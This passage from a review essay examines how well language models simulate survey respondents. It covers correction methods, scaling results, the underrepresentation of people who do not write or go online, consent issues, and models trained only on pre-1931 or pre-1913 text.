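One remedy is to ask the questions in sequence and include the simulated person's earlier answers in the prompt. Huang, Li and Shao (2026), in *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions*, fine-tuned models this way and found that the answers fitted together better. But in 11 of 12 comparisons, the distribution of answers to each question was less accurate than after fine-tuning on separate questions.

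Their own method uses two models. The first learns from separate answers and predicts how often each answer occurs. The second learns from real people's complete questionnaires, with the questions in random order, and writes 16 candidate questionnaires for each simulated respondent. A program then weights the candidates so that the overall share of each answer matches the first model's prediction, and draws the final respondents according to those weights, without editing any answers within a questionnaire.

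Suppose that, of every 100 questionnaires from the second model, 60 show support for both projects, 4 for only the wind farm, 6 for only the railway and 30 for neither. The wind farm then has 64 supporters and the railway 66, while the first model predicts 50 for each. Reweighting to match these predictions changes the four numbers to about 45, 5, 5 and 45, but keeps the odds ratio at 75. This ratio is the number who support both times the number who support neither, divided by the product of the other two numbers. The links between answers therefore come entirely from the second model. If it had produced unlinked answers, the odds ratio would have been 1 both before and after reweighting.

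The hardest test used the European Social Survey's questions about personal values. Huang, Li and Shao trained the models on nine questions and tested them on twelve others in new countries. These are the errors for Qwen3.5-9B:

| Method | Single answers | Combinations of answers | Cronbach's α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt without training | 0.078 | 0.141 | 0.470 |
| Fine-tuned on separate questions | 0.038 | 0.061 | 0.378 |
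| Fine-tuned in sequence | 0.054 | 0.075 | 0.099 |
| Two models with reweighting | 0.038 | 0.045 | 0.078 |

The first two columns are Jensen–Shannon divergences. Cronbach's α measures how consistently people answer a set of related questions. It is 0 when the answers are unrelated and close to 1 when they nearly always go together. The two-model method kept separate fine-tuning's accuracy on single answers and removed most of its error in α.

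The method doesn't need a huge survey either. When it was trained on 1,000 complete questionnaires and tested on new questions in familiar countries, the error in α was 0.066, compared with 0.406 for fine-tuning on separate questions. In a small consumer survey, the method also led to the most profitable choice of price and stock, but its lead over sequential fine-tuning could easily be chance because the test had only 97 respondents.

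The main weakness of these measures for studying coalitions is that they cover sets of questions designed to measure the same thing. People who agree with one item in a set usually agree with the rest. A coalition depends more on links between opinions on different subjects, such as taxes and immigration, which Huang and colleagues don't report separately. The method also needs complete questionnaires from people whose answers are related to one another in the same way as the target population's.

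### Simulated people with nearly the same preferences

In *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive*, Fuentes-Jofre and Candia (2026) studied the range of preferences across many policies. Their data came from 1,991 adults in Chile, 843 in France and 434 in Brazil, who had each made 20 choices between pairs of policy proposals. They gave the Chilean choices to nine open models with up to 32 billion parameters, and the French and Brazilian choices to three of those models. The prompt usually gave a person's age, sex and position on a left–right scale.

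Fuentes-Jofre and Candia then used a statistical model to place people and proposals on a two-dimensional map based on the choices. They aligned the simulated and human maps by the positions of the proposals and compared how widely the people were scattered. In the main comparisons, the variance of the simulated people's positions was 0.4% to 10.5% of the human variance.

The models predicted individual choices hardly better than guessing. In Chile, they chose the same proposal as the matched person 51 to 57% of the time, where a coin toss would score 50%. On each person's last two choices, the three models used in all the countries scored 53 to 61%, while always choosing the proposal that was more popular in people's earlier choices scored 68%.

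Small changes to the prompt had large effects. Swapping the order of the two proposals changed 12 to 31% of the choices. The original prompts also gave a person's political position as a number without saying which end of the scale was left. In Chile, the differences between left and right in Qwen3-32B's simulation had a correlation of −0.44 across proposals with the real differences, so the simulated divide was largely reversed. Labelling the ends of the scale raised the correlation to 0.41, but the simulated people became even more alike, with their variance falling from 6.2 to 1.6% of the human variance. The divide between left and right was also about 2.7 times as large as the real one. Someone using this simulation to find policies that both sides could accept would probably have chosen the wrong ones with the original prompts and found too few with the labelled scale.

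Some of the compression was unavoidable because most of the comparisons used each model's single most likely answer. Two simulated people with the same three recorded traits therefore always made the same choice between the same proposals. Longer descriptions might restore some variety, but neither raising the temperature nor using a larger model improved every measure.

### Three kinds of fidelity

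A simulation can be accurate in one respect and poor in another, so a researcher needs to know which kind of accuracy a correction improves. *Beyond the Mean* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared prompting, rectification and fine-tuning on a South Korean survey from May 2020. In the survey, 1,466 people rated the accuracy of 18 true and 18 false claims about COVID-19 on a four-point scale. The methods could use the answers of 74 people to simulate those of the other 1,392.

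The researchers scored how well each person tells true claims from false ones by subtracting the person's average rating of the false claims from their average rating of the true ones. Structural fidelity is how closely the links between this score and twelve traits, such as age and faith in intuition, match between simulated and real people. Marginal fidelity is how closely the distribution of simulated scores matches the distribution of real ones. Individual fidelity is how well each simulated person's score tracks the score of the real person being simulated.

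| Method | Structural agreement (1 is perfect) | Distance between distributions | Correlation for individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt, all claims at once | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.12 |
| Prompt, one claim at a time | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| Five example people, all claims at once | 0.51 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| Five example people, one claim at a time | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.27 |
| Fine-tuned, answers written as text | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.17 |
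| Fine-tuned, with an answer classifier | 0.85 | 0.17 | 0.37 |

Both fine-tuned versions started from Qwen3-8B. The better one had an added layer that chose among the permitted answers instead of writing them out. It scored best on all three measures, but only its lead in the distribution of scores was clearly larger than chance would produce. Prompting with one claim at a time came close on the other two measures without using the 74 people's answers. The best correlation, 0.37, accounts for only about 14% of the differences between people. Choi and colleagues used one pilot sample and trained each version once, so the ranking could differ with another 74 people.

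Rectification produced only average ratings, so the researchers couldn't score it on any of these measures. It helped when the simulated average was far off. For example, the simplest prompt gave false claims an average rating of 1.77, and rectification moved this to 2.12, closer to the true 2.04. But it moved an already accurate estimate of 2.02 further away, to 2.11. All four prompting methods ended up at 2.11 or 2.12, which suggests that the pilot sample's average largely determined the result.

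Fidelity also varied across subsamples, as did the error left after rectification in the diet study. The best simulator's structural agreement was 0.90 for people aged 20 to 39, 0.69 for those aged 55 to 69 and 0.40 for conservatives. The figure for conservatives is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.00 to 0.65, because there were only 215 of them. A pilot sample of 74 people would typically include about 11 conservatives, which is very few to learn from.

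The correlation for individuals was 0.17 among conservatives, 0.29 among independents and 0.22 among liberals, compared with 0.37 overall. So part of the model's apparent skill at predicting individuals probably came from predicting differences between political groups. The distributions of simulated scores were also further from the human ones within each political group than overall, so the groups' errors partly cancelled out when combined.

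### A comparison with a lookup table

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, tested whether simulated people give a researcher more information than a table of real answers. Their benchmark has ten questions from the General Social Survey, which covers the United States, and sixteen from the World Values Survey, which covers 63 countries. The models received only demographic details, such as age, education and, for Americans, political views. For comparison, a lookup table gave the most common answer among other real people with similar details.

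The researchers also measured how much of the variance in answers group membership explains. The excess in the table is the simulated share minus the human share, in percentage points, for the median combination of question and group. All the figures come from prompts that asked for a single answer.

| Predictor | Correct, US | Correct, 63 countries | Excess, US | Excess, 63 countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
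| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.6% | 17.9% | 2.6 | 3.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56.9% | 24.9% | 5.1 | 13.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.7% | 17.0% | 4.8 | 8.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 56.3% | 23.6% | 8.1 | 10.7 |
| Lookup table | 58.9% | 38.8% | | |

No language model beat the lookup table, and on the international questions they all did much worse. A standard statistical model trained on the same demographic details scored 62.2% on the American questions. When asked for percentages, the language models reproduced the overall distribution of American answers well but still didn't beat the table at predicting individuals' answers.

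The benchmark's simulations also exaggerated differences between groups. Political views account for about 1.5% of the variance in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67% in the simulations. Part of such an increase comes from variance collapse within groups, but the gaps between groups were also too large. With Sonnet, the median gap was 2.3 times the human one for American questions and 2.5 times for international ones. When Chen and colleagues used Sonnet to find the group with the most extreme view, they got the wrong group in 50% of the American cases and 72% of the international ones.

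The size of these exaggerations is uncertain because the simulated figures come from about 100 respondents per question, while the human figures come from the full surveys. Small samples produce larger gaps between groups by chance. Chance can't explain an increase from 1.5% to 67%, but it may account for some of the smaller increases.

### Does more computing help?

The larger Llama model was more accurate than the smaller one but exaggerated group differences more, so scale may reduce one error and worsen another. Ziems, Held and colleagues (2026) studied scale more systematically in *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* They first tested 85 models, ranging from 0.2 to 12 billion parameters, that had the same design and were trained on the same source of web text. Training each model took between 10^18 and 10^20 arithmetic operations. Because the models differed only in size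 and amount of training, any improvement must come from scale.

For the World Values Survey, the models predicted the distributions of answers for groups defined by seven traits in 17 countries and territories. For Psych-101, a collection of psychology experiments, they predicted each participant's next choice from the previous ones. For Americans' Changing Lives, a survey repeated with the same people since 1986, they predicted each person's 2019 answers from the earlier rounds.

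The researchers described the results with a scaling law:

log(L) = α + β log(C)

where L is the model's error, C is the number of operations used in training, and α and β are constants estimated from the results. A negative β means that the error falls by the same fraction each time computing grows tenfold. The fitted lines accounted for 97% of the variation in error for the psychology experiments, 88% for the panel and 85% for the World Values Survey. These percentages show that the improvement was regular, but not that it was large.

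This is encouraging for simulation because the models improved through ordinary training on web text, without being built to imitate survey respondents. But the best of these small models were still too weak to be useful, so Ziems and colleagues also tested 35 open base models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. They combined scores on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming into one measure of general ability, and checked whether more capable models were also better simulators.

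### Results by region

General ability accounted for 60% of the differences between models in how well they simulated Canadians, but only 8% for people in Myanmar and 6% for Pakistanis. The relationship was stronger for regions whose largest cities appeared more often in a sample of web text (a correlation of 0.7). So the gains in general ability that companies usually advertise predict progress in simulating Canadians fairly well, but barely predict it for Pakistanis.

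These percentages don't measure how accurate the simulations were. Average error by region ranged from a KL divergence of 0.23 for India to 0.48 for Myanmar. If a population splits 55 to 45, a model has an error of about 0.23 if it predicts 84 to 16, and about 0.48 if it predicts 92 to 8. Ziems and colleagues expect simulation to become more reliable than surveys in places like Canada and China. That seems premature, because the error for Canada was at least 0.23 and they didn't compare it with the error of a repeat survey.

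Simulations of Myanmar can still improve. Among the 85 controlled models, the error for Myanmar fell steadily as compute increased. The weak result among the open models may mean that training on mathematics and programming, which raises general ability, does little to teach a model what people in Myanmar think.

The researchers estimate that 83 times as much computing could bring the error for Myanmar close to zero. This assumes that the error falls by 0.25 with every tenfold increase in computing, but under their scaling law it falls by a constant percentage. With β at −0.25, each tenfold increase would cut the error by 44%, so 83 times as much computing would reduce it from 0.48 to about 0.16. Reaching 0.05 would take about 8,500 times as much. An error near zero isn't a realistic target for the smallest groups anyway, because with 30 real respondents and four answer options, even a perfect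 model would show an error of about 0.05 by chance.

### Choices and forecasts that improve little

Most of the psychology experiments should become easier to simulate with more computing. In one, participants repeatedly chose between options with unknown payouts, and the best open model predicted 72% of their choices. Ziems and colleagues estimate that about 40 times more computing would raise this to 90%.

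For at least a third of the experiments, the researchers don't expect scale alone to improve predictions. Larger models predicted choices well when each option's payouts were fixed and independent, but they didn't improve when the payouts were linked, so that people could learn about some options from others. They also did badly on some experiments about risk aversion, forgetting an old task while learning a new one, and people with amnesia or mental illness.

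To check whether the prompts caused the failures, the researchers fine-tuned models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters on Psych-101 and retested five of the difficult experiments. Larger models did significantly better in only one, which involved differences in how much people prefer immediate rewards. In two easier experiments used for comparison, larger models still did better. So the prompts probably don't explain the failures, though models larger than these might do better. Some of the choices may also be too random for any model to predict.

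Forecasts for the American panel improved steadily but very slowly with more computing, which is a bad sign for simulating people not yet born. The best model predicted 65% of the 2019 answers correctly, and gaining another five percentage points would take over 1,000 times more computing. If the trend continued, accuracy would never exceed about 77%.

### The largest closed models

Ziems and colleagues didn't test the closed models that many researchers use, and extending their results to the largest closed models of late 2026 is a long extrapolation. By a common rule of thumb (six operations per parameter per token), training the 34-billion-parameter model that did best on the panel took about 7 × 10^23 operations, already over 7,000 times as many as the largest controlled model took. Ziems and colleagues cite a scaling law that stayed accurate at 300 times the scale of the models used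 to fit it, but also an analysis of 45 models in which simulations of behaviour improved less and less as models grew.

Post-training is a bigger obstacle. The study used base models to avoid variance collapse, but companies normally sell access only to post-trained versions. A larger base model may represent a population more accurately without that accuracy carrying over to its commercial version.

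Chen and colleagues' results for the two Claude models are more direct evidence, although neither is among the largest models of late 2026. Sonnet, the more capable model, did better than Haiku on the international questions and slightly worse on the American ones, and it exaggerated group differences more on both. Two models are too few to establish a trend, and both were given only demographic details. Still, the results don't support the idea that a more capable closed model will correct stereotyping by itself.

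Larger closed models will probably predict average answers better, especially for populations that appear often in English text. The evidence that they will better reproduce how answers vary between people, or how one person's answers relate to each other, is much weaker, because Ziems and colleagues scored each answer separately and tested only base models. When researchers revalidate a simulation after switching to a newer model, they should therefore compare it with real people who have each answered several of the questions.

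## Can people who do not write be represented?

As models get larger, they improve more slowly for populations that seldom appear in online text. Some people appear there only when others describe them. Researchers can still correct a simulation of these people if somebody has interviewed them, so they need to know who these people are and which of them surveys reach.

### Who doesn't write

The usual count of people who can't read comes from UNESCO, the United Nations education agency. *Advancing inclusive education in a digital world*, a page from the UN's economic and social department (UN DESA), puts it at 739 million adults and young people in 2024, two-thirds of them women. *60 years on, global literacy reaches 88%* (Banerjee, 2026) gives regional figures of 347 million for Central and Southern Asia and 225 million for sub-Saharan Africa. The sub-Saharan figure rose from 196 million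 in 2015, even though the literacy rate improved, because the population grew faster.

The true number may be higher. *Mapping Language Literacy At Scale* (Lin, Wu and Mason, 2023) explains that literacy data often come from asking the head of a household whether the people in the home can read and write a simple sentence, so someone else often answers for those who can't read. Being able to read a sentence is also a low standard. *Adult Literacy Is Mysteriously Declining Across Many High-Income Countries* (Das, Dhuldhoya and Sager, 2026) reports that 28% of American adults are functionally illiterate. Some of them can read, but they struggle with tasks such as filling in forms, and few are likely to write much that ends up in a training set.

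Other people speak a language with little written text. *Unsung Challenges of Building and Deploying Language Technologies* (Joshi, Barnes and colleagues, 2019) describes Gondi, which has nearly 3 million speakers in India and no official script. A publisher trained local people to translate about 200 books from Hindi, which gave Gondi its first children's books. A model trained on these translations could learn Gondi words and grammar, but it wouldn't necessarily learn Gondi speakers' views, because the stories came from Hindi.

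The UN agency for digital technologies, ITU (2026), estimates that 2 billion people don't use the internet. In low-income countries 32% of people use it, compared with 93% in high-income countries. Internet use is 63% in rural areas and 82% in cities.

People who read online but never publish are the hardest to count, and many who do publish write very little. Lin and colleagues collected a month of public Facebook posts in twelve languages. After they removed very long posts and posts with links, the median length was 18 characters, the length of "Happy birthday Ana". Some people who publish little or nothing may still write to their families often in private messages.

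The groups overlap, so adding their sizes would count many people twice. A farmer who can't read may also be offline and speak a language that nobody writes.

Journalists, officials, aid workers and anthropologists do write about such people, so a model has descriptions of them. But outsiders choose what to record. A report on a drought may give the number of animals a herder lost without mentioning whether she trusts her neighbours or likes the president.

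### Non-writers whom surveys reach

If an interviewer reads the questions aloud and writes down the answers, the respondent doesn't need to read or write. Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Which Humans?*, note that the World Values Survey mainly uses face-to-face interviews in people's homes. Afrobarometer, which surveys public opinion in African countries, and many household health surveys work the same way.

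These surveys can provide enough answers to correct a simulation. Atari and colleagues used the latest World Values Survey data, which after cleaning had 94,278 respondents from 65 countries, or about 1,450 per country. Adult literacy in sub-Saharan Africa is 68.5%, so a typical sample there should include about 450 people without basic literacy. That is enough to estimate the share of them who would answer yes to a question to within about 5 percentage points, though the estimate is somewhat less precise when interviewers visit clusters of neighbouring homes, as they usually do. A researcher could use these answers to fine-tune a model or measure its error for this group. Fine-tuning on surveys has already made simulations of Americans without a high-school diploma more accurate.

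The answers may still be less reliable than those of other groups. *Improving Survey Participation in Low-Literacy Populations Through Value-Sensitive Conversational AI* (2026) argues that low-literacy populations are consistently among the least well measured. It focuses on India, where 57.9% of rural women could read in the 2011 census, compared with 79.1% of urban women. It also cites reviews showing that embarrassment and lack of privacy discourage truthful answers about sexual and reproductive health, especially from adolescents and rural women. If a researcher corrects a model with such answers, the model will reproduce what women say about contraception when relatives are listening, which may differ from what they would say in private.

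### When nobody has asked

The World Values Survey samples adults in private households, which leaves out people in refugee camps and workers' hostels. Interviewers may also avoid dangerous areas, or have no version of the questionnaire in a local language. If the people the survey misses also don't write, researchers have no record of their opinions in their own words.

Suppose half of a society is unobserved in this way, and 60% of the other half say yes to a question. If q is the percentage of unobserved people who would say yes, the figure for the whole society is

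0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × q = 30 + 0.5q

Since q can be anything from 0 to 100, the true figure lies between 30 and 80%. Interviewing everyone in the observed half would make the 60% exact but wouldn't narrow the range. This is a failure of identification, because collecting more data of the same kind can't determine the answer. A model trained only on the observed half doesn't narrow the range either. It can produce a single number, but that number depends on an assumption about q.

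The width of the range equals the unobserved share of the population. If only 5% of people were unobserved, the figure would lie between 57 and 62%, which is precise enough for most purposes. But the figure for the unobserved people could still be anything from 0 to 100%. A national estimate can therefore be nearly right without showing what people in refugee camps think.

### The assumption each method adds

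Suppose the observed half of a population is 80% townspeople, of whom 70% say yes, and 20% villagers, of whom 20% say yes. The unobserved half lives in remote settlements. A language model given a persona prompt predicts that 38% of the villagers and 54% of the people in remote settlements say yes. For the remote settlements, two other models predict 46% and 38%, and a model fine-tuned on the observed half predicts 10%. The table shows the conclusion each method would lead to with these made-up figures.

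| Method | Assumption about the unobserved people | Their share of yes | Whole society |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | They answer like the average observed person | 60% | 60% |
| Persona prompt | What others wrote about them is accurate | 54% | 57% |
| Average of three models | The models' errors about them cancel out | 46% | 53% |
| Rectification using villagers | The model is wrong by the same amount for them as for villagers | 36% | 48% |
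| Reweighting | They answer like their nearest observed neighbours, the villagers | 20% | 40% |
| Fine-tuning | Patterns linking traits to answers continue beyond the surveyed groups | 10% | 35% |

All the results lie between 30 and 80%, so the survey can't rule out any of them. Because there is no overlap, reweighting in this table also requires the researcher to assume that villagers can stand in for people in remote settlements, an assumption that ordinary reweighting doesn't need.

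A researcher can test each assumption on groups that have been surveyed. To test the nearest-neighbour assumption, the researcher could hide the villagers' answers and predict them from the townspeople's. The prediction would be 70%, but the true figure is 20%, so the assumption fails badly in the only case anyone can check. The test for rectification is whether the model's error is similar for townspeople and villagers. The test for an ensemble is whether its models make different mistakes about the surveyed groups that write least. The test for fine-tuning needs to leave out a whole type of community, because a test that left out random individuals would be too easy.

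Passing such a test makes an assumption more believable but doesn't prove it. The reason people are unobserved may also affect their opinions, as when people avoid interviewers because they distrust the government.

A weaker assumption gives a range instead of a single number. If the researcher assumes only that the share of yes answers in remote settlements is within 10 points of the villagers' share, it lies between 10 and 30%, and the figure for the whole society lies between 35 and 45%. Reporting this range is more honest than reporting 40%, and readers who find 10 points too optimistic can substitute their own number.

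Interviewing a few of the missing people would help far more. With a random sample of 100 from the unobserved half, researchers could estimate that half's share to within about 10 points and the whole society's to within about 5, narrowing the range from 50 points to about 10. But if 30% of those approached refused, their unknown answers would add 15 points to the range.

### Tests in countries far from the United States

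Atari and colleagues asked one of OpenAI's GPT models questions from the World Values Survey, 1,000 times each, and compared its answers on 262 variables with those of people in 65 countries. The model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States and Uruguay and furthest from those of people in countries such as Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan. Among the 49 countries with data on cultural distance from the United States, the more distant countries tended to have answers less similar to the model's (a correlation of −0.70).

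The model also described people in general in Western terms. When the researchers asked how an average person might complete the sentence "I am…", it mostly listed personal characteristics, such as being athletic. People in many non-Western societies more often mention family relationships and social roles.

This is good evidence that the model leaned towards Western answers by default, but weaker evidence about people who don't write. The match was more closely related to a country's wealth (0.85) than to its internet use (0.69), so a lack of online text may not be the main cause. The model also wasn't asked to answer the survey questions as an Ethiopian or a Pakistani.

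An updated version of *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023) compared answers from five GPT models, released between May 2020 and May 2024, with World Values Survey data. For the later models, naming the country in the prompt brought the answers closer to the survey data for 71 to 81% of countries and territories, but it didn't help for the rest.

Asking a model in another language isn't enough either. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) compared a multilingual model's moral and civic judgements in several languages with survey answers. The judgements varied with the language, but they didn't preserve the differences between countries. They matched the survey answers best for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic countries.

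National averages can hide errors about people who can't read. Suppose 30% of a country's adults can't read, and 22% of them answer yes to a survey question, compared with 62% of those who can. The national figure is 50%. A simulation in which half of each group says yes would match that figure but overstate support among people who can't read by 28 points. The World Values Survey records education, so researchers can at least check whether a simulation's errors are larger for people with no schooling than for graduates in the same country.

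Small-scale societies are harder to test because comparable human data are scarce. Atari and colleagues also compared the model with 31 populations on a task of choosing which two of three words belong together. The Mapuche, an Indigenous people of Chile and Argentina, answered in individual interviews. Participants from every other population took the test on a website, so people who are offline were missing from the human data too.

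### Imitating difficulty

A model that simulates someone who struggles to read may describe the struggle without reproducing its effects. *LLM-Based Visualization Evaluation* (Panda, 2026) tested this with charts rather than written text. Claude Sonnet 4.6 took on personas with low, medium and high skill at reading charts, and answered each of 53 test questions ten times for each persona. The low-skill prompt described someone who rarely sees charts, confuses labels with values and picks whatever stands out.

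| Test-taker | Correct, chart shown as an image | Correct, chart described in text |
|---|---|---|
| Low-skill persona | 75% | 98% |
| High-skill persona | 75% | 97% |
| No persona | 69% | 97% |
| Average person | 65% | |

The low-skill persona did as well as the high-skill one and better than the average person. It missed its target by more than the table shows, because Panda meant it to represent the bottom sixth of people, who got about half the questions right or fewer. On stacked bar charts, the low-skill persona got 91% right and the high-skill one 67%. With any of the three personas, the model's answers were further from the human distribution than with no persona.

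Panda argues that the model produces language associated with difficulty without having the difficulty. Few people who can't read a bar chart write about it, so the model has few examples of the mistakes they make. The results fit this argument, but they also fit a simpler explanation. The model can read many of these charts, and its post-training probably rewarded correct answers so strongly that a persona prompt couldn't override that training.

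The study covers one model, and its human scores came from workers on a website, who could presumably all read. Unlike opinion questions, chart questions have correct answers, so a model could fail this test and still predict the opinions of people who can't read. The result gives more reason to distrust simulations that test whether people can understand a medicine label or a ballot paper. A designer who relied on such a simulation could conclude that a confusing form was clear.

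### Adding people's own speech

Recorded speech lets people who don't write explain their views in their own words, so it can give a model information that outsiders' descriptions lack. Joshi and colleagues describe CGNet Swara, a telephone news service in rural India, and cite a study that found the service gave people a place to voice grievances and a feeling of being heard.

Such recordings show what people say but not how many others agree. People with a complaint are more likely to call, so anger may be more common among callers than among villagers as a whole. A researcher could use the recordings to learn which opinions exist and how people explain them, then interview a random sample to estimate how common each one is.

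Oral histories have a similar limitation, since the collector chooses the speakers and the topics. Fifty recordings of village elders, for example, wouldn't show what young women in the village think. But oral histories contain much more about each person, and one that covers the right subjects might support a simulation of its speaker, as the two-hour interviews with Americans did.

The researcher also has to decide how the model will use the recordings. A few hundred transcripts would have almost no influence if they were mixed into the trillions of words that a general model trains on. They are likely to have more effect in a prompt or as fine-tuning data.

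Voice interviews can reach many people who are offline. In low-income countries, ITU reports that 57% of people aged 10 and over own a mobile phone, but only 32% of the population use the internet. Even if an online survey reached every internet user there, the percentage of the whole population who would give a particular answer could fall anywhere within a 68-point range. A telephone survey that reached every phone owner would narrow that range to about 43 points, although the two figures cover slightly different ages. Interviewers would still need to meet people without phones in person, and probably many women who share a phone with their families.

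*Improving Survey Participation in Low-Literacy Populations Through Value-Sensitive Conversational AI* explores automated interviews for people with low literacy. Some respondents may find it easier to discuss embarrassing subjects with a machine than with a stranger, but a relative could still listen to the interview.

Automated interviews also require speech recognition, which Joshi and colleagues say is hard to build for languages with little data and many dialects. One system they describe borrows a model of sounds from another language, but it recognises only a small vocabulary. That could be enough for yes-or-no questions, but not for people to explain themselves, which is the main advantage of recording speech.

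People from the community can do much of this work and earn income from it. In a test that Joshi and colleagues cite, workers in rural India typed handwritten documents in Hindi and Marathi with 96.7% accuracy. Transcribing Gondi would be harder because it lacks the established script and spelling that Hindi and Marathi have. Two careful transcribers might spell the same Gondi word differently, and a model could treat the two spellings as different words.

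### What transcription and translation lose

Transcription errors can make groups appear to differ in opinion when they don't. Suppose 40% of the speakers of each of two dialects say yes. A speech recogniser transcribes 10% of the yes answers as no in the first dialect and 30% in the second, and makes no other errors. The transcripts will show 36% saying yes in the first dialect and 28% in the second. A model trained on them would learn an 8-point difference in opinion that comes entirely from the recogniser's errors.

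The researcher can correct this the same way they would correct a simulation's error, by having a speaker of each dialect listen to a random sample of the recordings.

Even a word-for-word transcript leaves out tone and hesitation. A quick "yes" and one that follows a long silence look the same on paper, but the second may be politeness rather than agreement.

Translation removes more information. Quechua speakers can add an ending that shows whether they witnessed something or only heard about it. If a translator writes both versions as "the mayor took the money", a rumour becomes an accusation. Having a second person translate the English back into Quechua would catch a wrong word but might miss the lost ending, because the sentence makes sense either way. A researcher might have to translate Gondi into Hindi and then into English, so meaning can be lost twice. Keeping the original recordings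 lets later researchers check the translation or use a model that works directly with sound.

### Consent

Someone who can't read can't check a written consent form or correct a transcript, but an interviewer can explain the project aloud, record the person's agreement and play the interview back. The explanation has to cover what the simulation will do, because agreeing to answer a health survey is different from agreeing that a model may later answer questions on behalf of people like you. That use of their answers is hard to explain to someone who has never used a chatbot, and hard to reverse, since deleting a recording doesn't remove its influence from a model already trained on it.

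Older oral histories also raise a problem of consent. The speakers agreed to talk to a historian or an archive, usually long before language models existed, and many have since died. Their families or communities may be able to give permission, but may disagree about whether to give it.

Removing names may not protect people in a small community, because neighbours may recognise a speaker from one detail about a land dispute. Lin and colleagues estimated literacy only for groups with at least 1,000 active Facebook users, to reduce the risk of identifying anyone. A village of 300 people would fall below that threshold. A simulation can also harm people who never took part. If it shows that a community would accept a low price for its land, a mining company could use that against everyone who lives there.

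Community-run collection gives local people more control over what to record, who may use the recordings and when to refuse, but it doesn't guarantee that everyone in the community has a say. If the organisers are mostly older men, for example, they may choose speakers like themselves. Organisers therefore still need to compare the speakers with the whole community by age, sex and household.

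## Can a model speak for people of the past?

Researchers can't interview the dead, but they can test a model's answers against what people of the past wrote, which they can't do for most other groups they can't reach. A researcher can withhold a passage written in 1910 from a model, have the model answer as the author might have, and compare the answer with the passage. This measures how well the model reproduces what people wrote, but not how well it reproduces the views of people who left no writing.

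Opinion polls don't go back far enough to help much with simulating people of the past. *AI-Augmented Surveys* (2023) predicts how Americans would have answered questions in years when a long-running survey omitted them, and checks the predictions against an archive of 17,828 national polls. The oldest poll in the archive is from 1935.

Researchers simulate people of the past in two ways. They can tell a present-day model to answer as if it were an earlier year, which takes little work, but the model has trained on text about later events. Or they can train a new model only on text from before a certain date, which gives it far less to learn from.

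### Telling a modern model to forget

A prompt can tell a model not to mention the First World War, but the war may still shape its answers. Suppose a researcher asks how a Belgian should have invested his savings in 1913. The model might favour American shares over a Belgian factory because it was trained on accounts of the German invasion, even if it never mentions the invasion.

A prompt can tell a model to answer as if from an earlier date, but it can't remove what the model knows about later events. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) tested prompts that set an earlier cutoff and got mixed results on factual, semantic and counterfactual questions. In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026), prompts based on recall worked better than direct or step-by-step prompting. The improvement was largest on questions like the Belgian one, where the later event is only a cause of something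 in the answer.

Later writing habits also appear in models' imitations of period prose. Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025), in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, gave GPT-4o passages from books published between 1905 and 1914, told it the date and asked it to continue in the same style. For comparison, they used GPT-1914, a small model (774 million parameters) they had trained only on books from 1880 to 1914. Another model, trained to date texts, estimated a date for each continuation. The table gives the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the distribution of those estimates and the distribution for real passages.

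| Source of the continuations | Divergence from real passages |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, one example of period prose | 0.310 |
| GPT-4o, 20 examples | 0.350 |
| GPT-1914 | 0.006 |
| GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned on about 2,000 period passages | 0.002 |

The dating model's estimates for GPT-4o's text peaked in the twenty-first century, and extra examples didn't help. Fine-tuning seems to solve the problem, but the dating model probably relied on coarse features of style, so it could miss a modern idea in old-fashioned prose.

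Underwood and colleagues therefore ran a harder test with 250 passages on subjects that people now understand differently. For example, many writers of the time blamed the disease beri-beri on a fungus, although the cause is a poor diet. A book from 1913 describes a richly coloured sunrise on the moon, because nobody had yet seen photographs of a world without an atmosphere. The researchers wrote a question to go with each passage, which served as the answer. They fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on about 200 of these pairs and tested it on the rest, repeating this until they had tested every question.

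Experts judged 80% of the fine-tuned model's answers plausible for 1914, compared with 64% of GPT-4o's and 48% of the untuned GPT-4o-mini's. They found the task difficult, partly because they had to decide how prejudiced an answer should be to suit the period. They didn't rate any real passages for comparison, so it's unclear how good 80% is.

In a second version, new experts saw the real passage beside the three models' answers and had to pick it out. They chose the real passage 56% of the time, the fine-tuned model's answer 30% of the time, and one of the other two answers 14% of the time. If the fine-tuned answers had been indistinguishable from real passages, the experts would have picked each about 43% of the time. So fine-tuning on a few hundred passages, which cost $29.50, made the answers much more convincing but still distinguishable from real passages.

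### Models that stop at a date

Levine, Duvenaud and Radford released talkie, one of the largest models trained only on historical text (*Introducing talkie*, 2026). It has 13 billion parameters and trained on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931, including books, newspapers, patents and court decisions. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues trained a 7.24-billion-parameter model on 54 billion tokens from 1700 to 1913 (*A Language Model from 1913*, 2026). Grigorian and Yaghoobian's TimeCapsule has 1.2 billion parameters and trained on 136,302 mostly British documents from 1800 to 1875 (*TIMECAPSULE*, 2026). Such models also exist in other languages, including Classical Chinese (*Lüshi-1840*, 2026).

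One way to check a model's cutoff is to measure the probability it assigns to descriptions of events from different years. Levine and colleagues did this for Talkie with events from the *New York Times*. In a similar test by Luo and colleagues, the probability started to fall around the cutoff for three date-limited models but stayed flat for a modern one.

Luo and colleagues also asked the models to explain 1,744 events from 1700 to 2025 and give the year of each. The strict score in the table requires correct information and the right year, and the lenient score only correct information. For the 1913 model, the table shows the one of two chat versions with the higher strict score.

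| Model | Events before cutoff, strict | Events before cutoff, lenient | Events after cutoff, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie, chat version | 34.5% | 53.3% | 0.9% |
| 1913 model, chat version | 6.2% | 20.3% | 0.6% |
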